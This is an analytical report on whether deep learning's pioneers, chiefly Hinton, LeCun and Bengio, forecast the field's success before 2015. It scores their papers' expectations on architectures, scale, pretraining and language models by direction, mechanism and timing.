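# What deep learning's pioneers predicted before 2015, compared with their later reputation for foresight

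## Who the pioneers are, what is claimed for them, and how a forecast is scored

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) behind today's chatbots, image generators and speech recognition. Its programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A small group of researchers worked on it through decades when most of their colleagues expected it to fail, and several of them have since won the highest prizes in computing and physics. Many people now believe that these researchers saw the success coming, and that their present views on where AI is going therefore deserve special trust. Whether they saw it coming has to be judged by what they wrote and said before about 2015, while the success was still in doubt or had only just begun.

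### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the strength of the connection it arrived on (the weight), adds up the results and passes on an output. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. Its inputs are the brightness of every pixel, and its outputs are ten probabilities, one for each digit. The weights start out random, so the first answers are no better than guesses. Training means showing the network a picture of a 2, strengthening the connections that pushed towards "2", weakening those that pushed towards other digits, and repeating with a great many pictures.

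Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, which learn the features they use so that engineers don't have to design them. In a network with several layers, changing one weight in the middle affects every later layer, and in the 1960s nobody knew how to train such networks efficiently. Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. For the error E on an example and a weight w, it computes the gradient ∂E/∂w, the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and replaces w with w − η ∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size. It starts at the last layer and works backwards, because the chain rule of calculus gives the gradients of each layer from those of the layer after it.

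A language model is a system trained to predict the next word or character of a text. Given the opening of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training compares those probabilities with the actual next word, and backpropagation adjusts the weights. ChatGPT and its rivals are very large language models that have had further training.

### From the perceptron to ChatGPT

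The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a network with a single layer of adjustable connections, in 1958, and made large claims for it. Interest cooled as researchers found how little one layer could compute. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book *Perceptrons* in 1969. *Neural Net Worth*, in Communications of the ACM, says that neural networks were in disrepute by 1972, when Geoffrey Hinton began graduate work in Edinburgh. Interest revived in the 1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers. Others had found the method earlier, but the 1986 paper made it popular. Yann LeCun used it at Bell Labs to train convolutional networks, which apply the same small learned filters at every position of an image. His system at one point read more than 10 percent of the cheques deposited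 in the United States, but it failed on larger and more complex images. Neural networks fell out of fashion again in the 1990s, and many researchers moved to other methods.

The turning point came in 2012, when Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in a public image recognition contest. The correct label was among its five best guesses 85 percent of the time, ten percentage points better than the previous year's winner. According to Understanding AI, the design had changed little since LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but AlexNet was far larger, with 60 million adjustable parameters compared with 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998. Two people from outside the neural network camp supplied the data and computing power that a network of this size needed. Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled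 pictures, while hardly thinking about neural networks, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had opened its graphics processors to general computing without AI specifically in mind. Hinton's group trained a speech recogniser on those chips in 2009, and the quality of the results surprised him. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, point to another cause, the spread of benchmarks, shared tests on which methods compete. Language models followed, and ChatGPT was released to the public at the end of November 2022.

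A reader commenting on the Understanding AI article concluded that the conventional wisdom had been right, because the components did not work until somebody combined them. That slightly overstates the case, since many sceptics thought the approach could never work even in principle. But someone could have said correctly in 1998 that neural networks could not yet recognise ordinary photographs, and a researcher could back the method that eventually succeeded for thirty years without knowing what it needed.

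### The seven researchers

In this report, "pioneers" means the neural network researchers whom others now credit with the success of deep learning. To be included, a researcher must be credited with a method, result or laboratory that mattered to that success, and must have left work or statements from before 2015 that readers can check. Seven people qualify.

- Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto and later Google, co-wrote the 1986 paper on backpropagation and led the 2012 team.
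- Yann LeCun developed convolutional networks and from 2013 headed AI research at Facebook.
- Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, published an early neural language model in 2000, and his group introduced a form of attention, a mechanism that language models now depend on.
- Terrence Sejnowski, a physicist turned neuroscientist, invented the Boltzmann machine with Hinton.
- Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students behind AlexNet, went on to co-found OpenAI.
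- Jürgen Schmidhuber developed, with Sepp Hochreiter, a widely used network with a memory for sequences.
- Shane Legg co-founded the laboratory DeepMind in 2010. He is the loosest fit, since his credit rests on the laboratory and not on a method.

Choosing people by how things turned out creates a bias, because it leaves out anyone who was just as hopeful about neural networks but is now forgotten. The wider term "enthusiasts" covers everyone who publicly forecast success for neural networks, credited or not.

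### What people claim for them

The citations for the pioneers' two major prizes praise their technical work and don't mention prediction. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2019) gave its 2018 Turing Award to Hinton, LeCun and Bengio for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gave the Nobel Prize in Physics to Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". ACM came closest to crediting foresight in the accompanying announcement, but there it praised persistence, placing the three among a small group who by the early 2000s "remained committed to this approach" and who met with scepticism when they tried to revive it.

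The press goes further. Joshua Rothman, who profiled Hinton for *The New Yorker* in 2023, explained his importance in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* by saying that Hinton kept working when nobody thought the technology would succeed, and that "he's ultimately been proven right". Rothman's next point was that Hinton is now scared of the technology. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), host Meghna Chakrabarti told Hinton that she wanted to understand his work first, so that listeners could take his predictions "with much greater seriousness". *The Man Who Built The Mind*, a 2026 opinion piece in Modern Ghana, calls his career as a builder "the entire reason his warning carries weight". Hinton knowingly uses this standing. According to iefimerida's *Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, he told the makers of a recent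 documentary that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he has a duty to put all of it at risk.

These remarks argue both from Hinton's expertise (he built the technology, so he understands it) and from his track record (he was right before, so he may be right again). His expertise would be just as real if he had never predicted anything, but his track record has to be checked.

The forum essay *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* makes the track-record argument more carefully than the press does. The writer had seen a friend change his mind about the dangers of AI on Hinton's word, and wondered whether that was sound. The essay gives Hinton, LeCun and Bengio extra credence as "AI researchers whose predictions were accurate", because their intuitions led them to neural networks while rule-based AI dominated and they stayed through a dry period from the late 1990s to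 the mid 2000s. It then reduces that credence for two reasons. They chose neural networks because the brain is one, but the method probably works because large networks form rich representations, and like nearly everybody, they failed to predict the pace of the most recent years. The essay also notes at the start that Hinton and Bengio think AI may threaten humanity's existence and LeCun does not, so a record that all three share cannot help anyone decide which of them to believe. It cites no dated predictions to support the word "accurate", only the fact that the three chose neural networks and refused to leave the field.

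Huang takes the opposite view. According to the Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika, he told the podcaster Ezra Klein in 2026 that he is very fond of Hinton but hates his predictions, and that every one of them has proved wrong. He objected in particular to Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, and said that a number is not scientific just because a scientist says it. The same newspaper reports Hinton's reply to his critics, that he is not predicting a specific event and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. Huang sells the chips that AI runs on. He also cannot show that every prediction was wrong, because the decades that the risk estimate covers have not passed.

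Robert Wright, who interviewed Hinton in 1983, takes a middle position. In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), he writes that the power of today's language models was implicit in what Hinton was advocating, "but only in a vague way", and that neither Hinton nor anyone else grasped it until much later.

Few people on either side cite actual predictions. In a 2023 forum thread, someone asked, "Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?" The questioner could name only one, from 2016, four years after AlexNet.

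### What counts as a forecast

A forecast is a statement about the future that is specific enough to be found right or wrong. Hinton's 2016 statement, cited in that thread, qualifies. He said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, though it might take ten.

Much of what passes for prediction is a research commitment, a choice to work on a particular approach. It shows belief in the approach's promise but states no date or result. A notice from Carnegie Mellon University, where Hinton taught in the 1980s, carries the remark that over four decades "he never really wavered", which is good evidence of conviction. In Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he explained that he was convinced because people have brains, so networks of neurons must be able to learn complicated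 things. This is a decent argument that the approach could work, but it doesn't indicate whether success would take ten years or three hundred. He also said in the interview that most ideas a researcher holds against the whole field turn out to be wrong.

An invention is different again, because it can succeed whatever its inventor expected. In 1983, Hinton and Sejnowski devised the Boltzmann machine, a network that learns characteristic features of its training data and can produce new examples of the same kind. By Hinton's account, they were convinced that the brain must work this way and thought they might win the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. Some forty years later, the Academy honoured the work with the Nobel Prize in Physics for its part in machine learning.

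A recollection is a later account of an earlier expectation. In the same interview, Hinton said he had always thought superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people, "was a long way off". He may remember correctly, but he already knew how things had gone, so a recollection is weaker evidence than a statement made at the time.

### Direction, mechanism and timing

Each forecast gets up to three separate marks, for direction, mechanism and timing. Direction is whether the predicted development happened at all. Mechanism is whether it happened by the means the forecaster named, such as more layers, more data, faster chips or a particular kind of network. Timing is whether it happened when the forecaster said it would.

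The old dispute over neural networks was mostly about direction, and Hinton won it. He told WBUR that his opponents took logic for the right model of intelligence and thought a network with random starting weights could never learn anything complicated. Whether the pioneers were right about mechanism is harder to judge. One reader answered the forum essay's "wrong reasons" objection by saying that the pioneers copied the brain for its abilities and ended up with very capable networks, so the resemblance may be no accident. To keep such disputes out of the scoring, a forecaster gets credit for a mechanism only if he named it at the time.

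For timing there is a number. The timing ratio is the time an event actually took to arrive, divided by the time the forecaster allowed for it:

timing ratio = years taken ÷ years forecast

This report scores a forecast by dividing the number of years the event took by the number of years predicted. If an engineer said in 1990 that computers would transcribe telephone calls within five years, and they first did so in 2005, the ratio would be 15 ÷ 5, or 3. If the engineer had said thirty years, it would be 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the event came on time, and a ratio below 1 means it came sooner than predicted. For short forecasts, a delay of two years can triple the ratio, so the number of years should appear beside it. The event also needs a fixed definition. "Human-level AI" here means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, unless the forecaster defined it otherwise.

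A single overall verdict on a forecast is not enough, as the radiology forecast shows. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, and said that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong on timing but not on direction. A participant in the forum thread had already drawn a different distinction, saying that deep learning does beat the average radiologist at many tasks but that hospitals still need to train radiologists. On that reading, the mechanism was right, the direction was right for images and wrong for the profession, and the timing was wrong. The forecast is scored on what Hinton said in 2016, not on his later narrowing of it. By May 2025, about eight and a half years had passed without the result he had described, so the ratio was at least 1.7 against his five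 years. It was still below 1 against his "might be ten", and people in the thread argued over this point. When a forecaster gives a main date and a fallback, the main date sets the ratio and the fallback is recorded beside it.

Some forecasts lack one of the parts:

- **Open-ended.** Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2012 that his approach "scales beautifully", a remark preserved in Built In's *The History of Deep Learning*. It can earn marks for direction and mechanism. It has no date, so it gets no timing ratio, and it cannot count as a success on timing either.
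- **Conditional.** "If computers become a thousand times faster, networks will understand speech" gets marks only once computers are that much faster. If the condition never comes about, the forecast drops out. A timing ratio needs a date as well as a condition.
- **Unresolved.** If the allotted time has run out and nothing has happened, the ratio is a minimum that grows every year. If time remains, there is no mark yet. In December 2024 Hinton gave a 50 percent chance of AI smarter than people arriving in between four and 19 years, a window that opens in December 2028 and closes in December 2043. His forecast of a "Chernobyl-type" AI event, such as an attack that blacks out the power supply, by the end of 2026 or in 2027, reported in Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*, will come due much sooner.

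If a forecaster gives a year by which he thinks an event is 50 percent likely, that year counts as his predicted date, because no single outcome can refute odds of 50 percent.

Revising a forecast creates a new one and doesn't change the original's score. A radiologist writing in The New Republic complained that predictions like Hinton's "can always be updated", however often they fail. She noted that he had since given deep learning another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists.

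## What the pioneers' technical papers predicted about architectures and scale

The pioneers' technical papers record which designs they expected to work and whether they thought bigger networks would work better. The wording of a published paper is fixed, whereas Hinton could narrow his radiology forecast years after making it. Researchers rarely dated the predictions in their papers, so none of the expectations below has a timing ratio. They also write to persuade reviewers, which encourages optimism about their own methods and discourages bold claims about the distant future. They may also have had expectations that they left out of their papers.

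### Backpropagation and convolutional networks, 1986 to 1998

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams tried backpropagation on very small problems. One network learned to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its centre. It had only two units between input and output and took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. A larger network learned 100 facts about the relatives in two family trees, then correctly answered four that the researchers had held back. They concluded that a fairly simple procedure could build useful internal features that nobody had designed, but they made no forecast about much larger networks.

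The closest they came to a prediction about scale was a remark about local minima. Backpropagation changes a network's weights in small steps that reduce its error, so it can get stuck where no small step helps, even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues had met this problem only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. Adding a few connections gave the network new directions to move in, which let it get around the local minima. If that held generally, larger networks would be easier to train, and later experience has mostly borne this out. But the observation came from toy problems, and twenty years later researchers commonly blamed local minima for the failure of deep networks.

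The three also conceded that backpropagation was not a plausible account of how brains learn, and thought it was worth looking for a more plausible method. Engineers turned out not to need one, since AlexNet and today's language models all learn by backpropagation. But the three had only recommended a search and did not forecast that engineers would need such a method, so this does not count as a wrong prediction.

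The pioneers may well have hoped for more than they printed. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the AlexNet paper, later appeared in Communications of the ACM with an added passage saying that supporters of backpropagation had expected a great deal of it in the 1980s and had been disappointed.

LeCun made a more specific bet, on convolutional networks. In these networks, learned filters pick out features such as edges, and pooling layers then take the average or maximum over small neighbourhoods, so that a slight shift in the picture makes little difference. In their 1998 paper on reading documents, LeCun, Léon Bottou, Bengio and Patrick Haffner argued that recognition systems improve when engineers rely more on learning and less on hand-designed rules. For images, they were right about both the value of learning and the kind of network to use, since AlexNet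 had the same basic design. But their argument gave no way to predict that photographs would take a network a thousand times larger than theirs.

### The case for depth

By the mid-2000s most machine learning researchers preferred kernel machines, of which the support vector machine is the best known. A kernel machine compares a new example with stored training examples and adds up the weighted similarity scores. Training cannot get stuck on a solution that is merely better than similar ones, so it reliably finds the best one. In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, Bengio and LeCun (2007) argued that such "shallow" methods could not lead to machines that perceive, reason and use language. The paper appeared in a book about large kernel machines, whose readers were likely to favor the methods it criticized.

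As part of their argument, Bengio and LeCun cited a proof that a common type of kernel machine needs at least 2^(*d*−1) stored examples to tell whether *d* inputs, each 0 or 1, contain an odd or even number of ones. For 20 inputs that is 524,288 examples, and each further input doubles the number. Flipping any single input reverses the answer, so the most similar stored examples are misleading. A layered computation can instead compare the inputs in pairs, then compare the results in pairs, and finish in five rounds for 20 inputs. The problem has no practical use, but they expected object recognition to resemble it, since a small shift or a change of light can alter almost every pixel without altering the object.

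Bengio and LeCun also reported test results on 58,320 pairs of pictures of toys against cluttered backgrounds. A support vector machine got 43.3 percent wrong and a convolutional network 7.2 percent, and the network trained in about half the time. They objected that the training time of most kernel methods grew at least with the square of the number of examples, so a hundred times more data would take at least ten thousand times longer. They wanted methods that could learn from millions of examples, which is the earliest clear sign in these papers that the pioneers thought the amount of data would matter.

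In "Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI" (2007), Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun adapted a scheme of Hinton's to sort their colleagues' strategies into "defeatism" (design a new solution by hand for every task), "denial" (existing kernel machines can already learn anything) and "optimism" (look for one kind of learner that suits most tasks animals and people can do). They placed themselves among the optimists and wrote that recent work foreshadowed "new breakthroughs". They were right about the direction of the field, as AlexNet beat kernel-style methods at classifying photographs five years later.

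Their prediction about mechanism is harder to judge, because they named two ways of training a deep network. One was ordinary backpropagation in a convolutional network, which LeCun had used since 1989 and AlexNet later used too. The other was unsupervised pretraining, which was the one that excited them in 2007. In September 2006, LeCun had told an audience in his slides, *Energy-Based Models* (LeCun, 2006), that training "Deep Belief Networks" was "a necessary step" towards recognising objects however their appearance varies. He was wrong if he meant Hinton's new networks of that name, but right if he meant deep networks in general, which he asked how to train in his next line.

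### How unsupervised pretraining worked

Before 2006, deep networks other than convolutional ones usually did no better than networks with one or two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and often did worse. Unsupervised pretraining means training a network first on data without labels, then adjusting it for a task. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, did this one layer at a time. For handwritten digits, the usual version of the method went as follows:

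1. Show the first layer many pictures without saying which digits they are, and train it to capture enough of each picture to reproduce it.
2. Fix those weights, pass every picture through the layer and record its outputs.
3. Treat the outputs as a new set of data and train a second layer on them in the same way. Repeat for as many layers as needed.
4. Add a final layer with one output per digit, and use labelled pictures and backpropagation to adjust all the weights together.

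In step 1, Hinton and his co-authors used a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simplified form of the network that Hinton and Sejnowski had devised in 1983. It has one set of units for the pixels and one for the features, with connections only between the two sets. For the weight *w* between pixel *i* and feature *j*, the learning rule is

change in *w* ∝ ⟨*v_i h_j*⟩ for real pictures − ⟨*v_i h_j*⟩ for the network's own reconstructions

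where *v_i* is 1 if the pixel is on, *h_j* is 1 if the feature is on, and the angle brackets mean an average. If pixel and feature are on together more often in real pictures than in the reconstructions, the weight goes up. If less often, it goes down. Learning stops when the network's imitations have the same statistics as the data.

The method was attractive because it could train each layer without sending an error signal back through all the others. Hinton and colleagues showed mathematically that each added layer could improve the whole network's model of the data. They tested a network with three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights, fine-tuned with a method of their own. It misclassified 1.25 percent of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 1.4 percent for a support vector machine and 1.5 percent for the best general-purpose backpropagation network. According to Bengio and LeCun,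 a version fine-tuned with backpropagation instead lowered the error to 0.95 percent.

Hinton and his co-authors expected the method to work quickly in networks with "millions of parameters and many hidden layers". They reported that they were working on a network that learned a picture of a digit together with the sound of somebody saying it. They also valued the method because each weight changed according to only the two units it connected, as one would expect of a real synapse. Hinton and his 1986 co-authors had wanted people to look for this kind of brain-like rule.

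Several experiments made pretraining look necessary. Bengio's group found that a pretrained deep network beat both a shallow network and a deep one of the same design that started from random weights. Pretraining each layer with labels gave worse results than pretraining without them, probably because layers trained on labels too early discard information that later layers need. Bengio and LeCun concluded that pretraining helped mostly by giving backpropagation a better starting point.

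"Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI" (2007) also contains evidence that pretraining mattered much less for vision. Convolutional networks with five to seven layers trained well from random weights. Bengio and LeCun had no firm explanation, but suspected that sharing weights across positions made training less likely to fail. Pretraining the first layer of one such network cut its error on handwritten digits only from 0.70 to 0.60 percent. A reader in 2007 could have concluded that large convolutional networks might do without pretraining, but Bengio and LeCun still put their hopes in it.

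### Why vision could do without it by 2012

Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) attributed part of the change to better initialisation, the choice of random starting weights. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by a factor at each layer. If the weights are so small that each layer halves the signal, after eight layers it is 1/256 of its original size, and the early layers barely learn. If the weights are too large, the units reach their limits and stop responding to small changes. In 2010, Xavier Glorot and Bengio showed how to choose starting weights between these extremes, so that signals could flow in both directions.

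Different units also helped. Older networks used functions such as tanh, which flatten out for large inputs, so the error signal nearly vanishes there. The rectified linear unit outputs max(0, *x*), so it passes positive inputs on unchanged and never flattens out for them. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton compared rectified linear and tanh units in a four-layer network. With rectified linear units, the network reached a given training error six times faster. They thought this speed had made their experiments with large networks possible.

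The rest came from labelled data and graphics processors (GPUs). The contest supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs, and Krizhevsky and colleagues made more by cropping and mirroring them. Their network could still have memorised the training pictures, so they used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step. This prevents units from relying on particular other units. Training took five to six days on two GPUs, which was hundreds of times faster than on an ordinary processor, according to Understanding AI.

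So by 2012 backpropagation could train deep networks without pretraining, and there were enough labelled pictures to learn the features directly. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that they had left out unsupervised pretraining "to simplify our experiments", although they expected it to help. Their winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had been pretrained on all 15 million labelled pictures in ImageNet. It got 15.3 percent of the contest's pictures wrong, where a picture counted as wrong if the correct label was not among five guesses. A single network without pretraining got 18.2 percent wrong, which would still have beaten the runner-up's 26.2 percent.

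Hinton had led the work that made pretraining popular, and his own team then produced the best evidence that it was unnecessary for vision. To its credit, the team followed the results. But for about six years, leading pioneers had been mistaken about how to achieve deep networks, even though they were right to pursue them.

### Whether language models vindicated the idea

Defenders of the 2006 papers can reply that pretraining came back. In outline, large language models are trained in the same two steps as those papers described. A model first learns from a huge amount of unlabelled text, and its developers then adapt it to tasks such as answering questions. Researchers call the first step self-supervised learning because the text itself supplies the right answer, which is the next word.

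The reply works less well for the statements about pretraining. In 2006 and 2007, the pioneers recommended pretraining mainly because they thought backpropagation could not train most deep networks from a random start. Language models start from random weights, and backpropagation successfully trains all their layers at once. Their developers do not build them up layer by layer or use Boltzmann machines.

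"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (2012) gave a different reason. It predicted that unsupervised pretraining would help, especially if computing power allowed much larger networks while the supply of labelled data failed to keep up. That describes fairly well what happened with text, where unlabelled material is abundant and labels are expensive. Bengio gave a similar reason in 2013, when he pointed out that unsupervised methods had won two contests in 2011 on transfer learning, the reuse of what a system learned on one task for another. The pioneers deserve credit for predicting the general direction and identifying the shortage of labels. But these predictions were about pretraining in general, and the 2012 paper was concerned with images and video. Any evidence that the pioneers expected next-word prediction to lead to general abilities would have to come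 from their separate papers on text.

### What they expected from bigger networks

"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (2012) also contains the clearest forecast about scale, that its results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". GPU memory and acceptable training time had limited the network's size, and every increase in size so far had improved the results. According to the paper, the network was still many orders of magnitude short of the part of the human visual system that recognises objects.

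"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (2012) predicted that its results could be improved "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available." GPUs did become faster, datasets grew, and image recognition improved rapidly. But "simply" claims too much, because much of the improvement came from better designs. In 2015 a Microsoft team won the ImageNet contest with an error of 3.57 percent, using about the same number of training pictures as the 2012 paper. Its network had 152 layers, which the team could train only because it had added connections that skip over layers. Krizhevsky and his co-authors also hoped to train very large networks on video, which contains information that still pictures lack, but this report does not count that hope as a prediction.

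The forecast may not have taken much foresight, because it extended a trend that the authors had just measured and appeared in the paper that reported their success. Hinton had seen the value of the hardware earlier. He later told a journalist, in an account retold by Understanding AI, that he had emailed Nvidia in 2009 to say he had just told a thousand machine learning researchers to buy its cards. That was good advice three years before AlexNet, but he gave it after his speech recogniser had already worked on them.

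Bengio went further in May 2013, writing that models would have to become much larger as researchers approached tasks on the scale of human intelligence. He reasoned that understanding the world as well as people do must take far more knowledge than existing models could hold, and he noted that experiments increasingly showed larger models doing better. He also expected most new computing power to come from running many processors in parallel. All of this was correct. In 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many as AlexNet.

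Bengio was less sure that existing training methods could achieve this. He and his student Yann Dauphin had measured how many training errors each additional unit removed, for a fixed amount of training. The number fell as the network grew, until each new unit removed less than one error on average, which is worse than memorising a single misclassified picture. He suspected that weights interfere with each other more in a larger network, because changing one alters the best value for the rest. He concluded that the computation needed would probably rise much faster than the size of the model.

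The computation used in training did rise faster than model size, but largely because developers also trained larger models on more data. The difficulty Bengio feared did not stop them. He had suggested some of the remedies himself, including skip connections and ways of keeping signals centred as they pass through the layers, and methods related to both became standard. But he listed them among many other options and did not say which would succeed.

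The remedy Bengio promoted most was conditional computation. In an ordinary network, every weight is used for every answer. Bengio proposed gating units that would switch off whole groups of other units when an input did not need them, so that the computer could skip the work. He compared this to a decision tree, which can reach one of a million end points after about 20 yes-or-no questions. GPT-3 did not work this way, but many later language models do something similar, sending each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. Bengio gets only partial credit for the mechanism because he wanted gates that could combine much more freely. He was wrong that making processors wait for each other at every step would be too inefficient, since large training runs today mostly do this.

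Bengio also doubted that size alone would produce abstract thinking. He described a task that looked simple, roughly deciding whether a picture contains several objects of the same kind. Every standard method he and a colleague tried had failed at it, and a deep network succeeded only after they taught its middle layer to recognise the objects. Bengio hypothesised that machines might need lessons of increasing difficulty, or something like the way human culture passes on ideas. Large networks have since learned many multi-step tasks without anyone teaching their middle layers separately.

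In their May 2015 review of deep learning for Nature, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton acknowledged that the success of networks trained on labelled data had overshadowed unsupervised learning. But they expected unsupervised learning to become far more important in the longer term, because people and animals learn mostly by observing the world, not by being told the name of every object. The success of language models has since borne out their general prediction, though reasoning from how people and animals learn did not identify the method those models use. For vision, the three expected much of the progress to come from systems that combined convolutional networks with recurrent networks, which process information step by step, and that learned by trial and error where in a picture to look. Vision improved over the following decade, but most of the gains did not come from this combination.

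### Inventions that resemble later designs

Schmidhuber's work of 1991 raises a different problem. He designed a pair of networks in which one learns to rewrite the weights of the other while it runs. These "fast weights" serve as a short-term memory. For each item in a sequence, the first network produces a key *k* and a value *v*, both lists of numbers, and adds their product to the weights of the second. When a query *q* arrives, the second network returns

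(Σ *v_i k_i*ᵀ) *q* = Σ *v_i* (*k_i* · *q*)

The right-hand side is a sum of the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. The transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most language models now use, computes the same kind of sum but first turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one. Schmidhuber correctly points out this mathematical resemblance in his 2022 history of the field.

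The equation supports a strong claim to priority for the idea, but it is not a forecast. A forecast would need a statement from the time that machines built this way would come to lead the field, or at least achieve some particular result. The skip connections of 2015 are similar. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams noted in 1986 that connections could skip intermediate layers, but nobody would say they had predicted 152-layer networks. Researchers try many designs, and once one succeeds, it is easy to find earlier versions of it and forget the other designs.

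### The papers' expectations and what happened

| Paper | Expectation | What happened | Direction and mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumelhart and colleagues, 1986 | Extra connections help a network get past poor local minima | Very large networks proved trainable | Direction right; mechanism plausible, but tested only on toy problems |
| LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Haffner, 1998 | Learning will do better than hand-designed rules | AlexNet won in 2012 with the same basic design | Both right for images |
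| Hinton and colleagues, 2006 | Layer-by-layer pretraining will make large deep networks quick to train | Deep networks succeeded, mostly without it | Direction right; mechanism wrong |
| LeCun, 2006 | Vision requires training "Deep Belief Networks" | Convolutional networks trained on labels succeeded | Right if he meant deep networks in general, otherwise wrong on mechanism |
| Bengio and LeCun, 2007 | Deep networks will go beyond kernel machines in perception | They did so on photographs in 2012 | Direction right; right about convolutional networks, wrong about pretraining |
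| Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2012 | Faster GPUs and bigger datasets will be enough to improve results | Results improved, with new designs as well | Direction right; mechanism incomplete |
| Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2012 | Unsupervised pretraining will help, especially where labels are scarce | Little effect on vision at first, then central to language models | Direction right, mainly for text; mechanism right only in outline |
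| Bengio, 2013 | Models must become much larger, using parallel processors | GPT-3 had nearly 3,000 times AlexNet's parameters | Both right |
| Bengio, 2013 | Large networks will become harder to train, and conditional computation will help | Ordinary networks kept growing; many later models use a form of gating | Direction mixed; mechanism partly right |
| LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015 | Unsupervised learning will become far more important | Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text | Direction right; no particular method named |
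| LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015 | Vision will advance through networks that learn where to look | Vision advanced mainly by other means | Direction right; mechanism wrong |

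## What the pioneers' technical papers predicted about language

A modern language model learns to represent words as lists of numbers. It also writes fluent text, and after training mainly to predict the next word, it can translate, summarise and answer questions. A researcher could have expected any one of these developments without the others. In the 1990s, for instance, someone might have wanted learned word representations only to make speech recognisers more accurate, or might have expected computers to write grammatical but meaningless sentences. Whether the pioneers foresaw ChatGPT depends mostly on whether they expected general ability to come from predicting text.

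Their papers on text give no dates either, so timing plays no part in the verdicts.

### Hinton's family-tree network

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, gave a fuller account of the family-tree network from that year's backpropagation paper and explained at length what he wanted it to show. He drew up two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, with the same shape. Together they contain 104 facts such as "Colin has-aunt Jennifer". The network received the first two parts of a fact and had to supply the third:

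1. Twenty-four input units stood for the people and twelve for the relationships. To ask about Colin's aunts, Hinton switched on the "Colin" unit and the "has-aunt" unit.
2. The people units fed into a group of six units, and the relationship units into another six. The network therefore had to describe each person by a pattern of activity across only six units.
3. Those two groups fed a layer of twelve units, which fed a layer of six.
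4. The last layer had 24 output units, one for each person. The units for Colin's two aunts were supposed to come on and the rest to stay off.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, and tested it on the other four. It got all four right when it started from one set of random weights, and three when it started from another. In Nature, Rumelhart and colleagues reported only the perfect score.

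He was more interested in what the six units that encoded people had learned. One distinguished the English from the Italians, one encoded a person's generation, and one encoded the branch of the family. The network learned these categories on its own because they made the facts easier to store. Most of the units did not encode nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position in the family tree had nearly the same pattern, and what the network learned about one family helped it with the other.

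Hinton wanted to contribute to a debate in psychology between two theories, one in which a concept is a set of features and another in which it is defined by its relations to other concepts. He showed that a network could learn useful features from relations alone. In earlier demonstrations, the experimenter had usually chosen the patterns that represented concepts by hand.

In recent talks Hinton has presented this network as a tiny language model and an ancestor of today's large ones. He made the comparison before ChatGPT. In his 2012 online course he taught the family trees in a lecture called *Learning to predict the next word*, although notes on another lecture, *Lecture 4b*, show that he was also still using them to compare the two theories of concepts.

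There is a good case for calling the 1986 network an ancestor of today's language models. If "Colin has-aunt Jennifer" is read as a three-word sentence, the network predicted the last word from the first two. It turned each symbol into a pattern of numbers, which it learned by backpropagation. In On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton explained that today's models convert the symbol for "cat" into a big vector (a list of numbers) that captures a lot of information about the word. The network's six people units did the same for Colin on a very small scale. The link is also documented, because Bengio's group cited the 1986 paper as a source for their language model.

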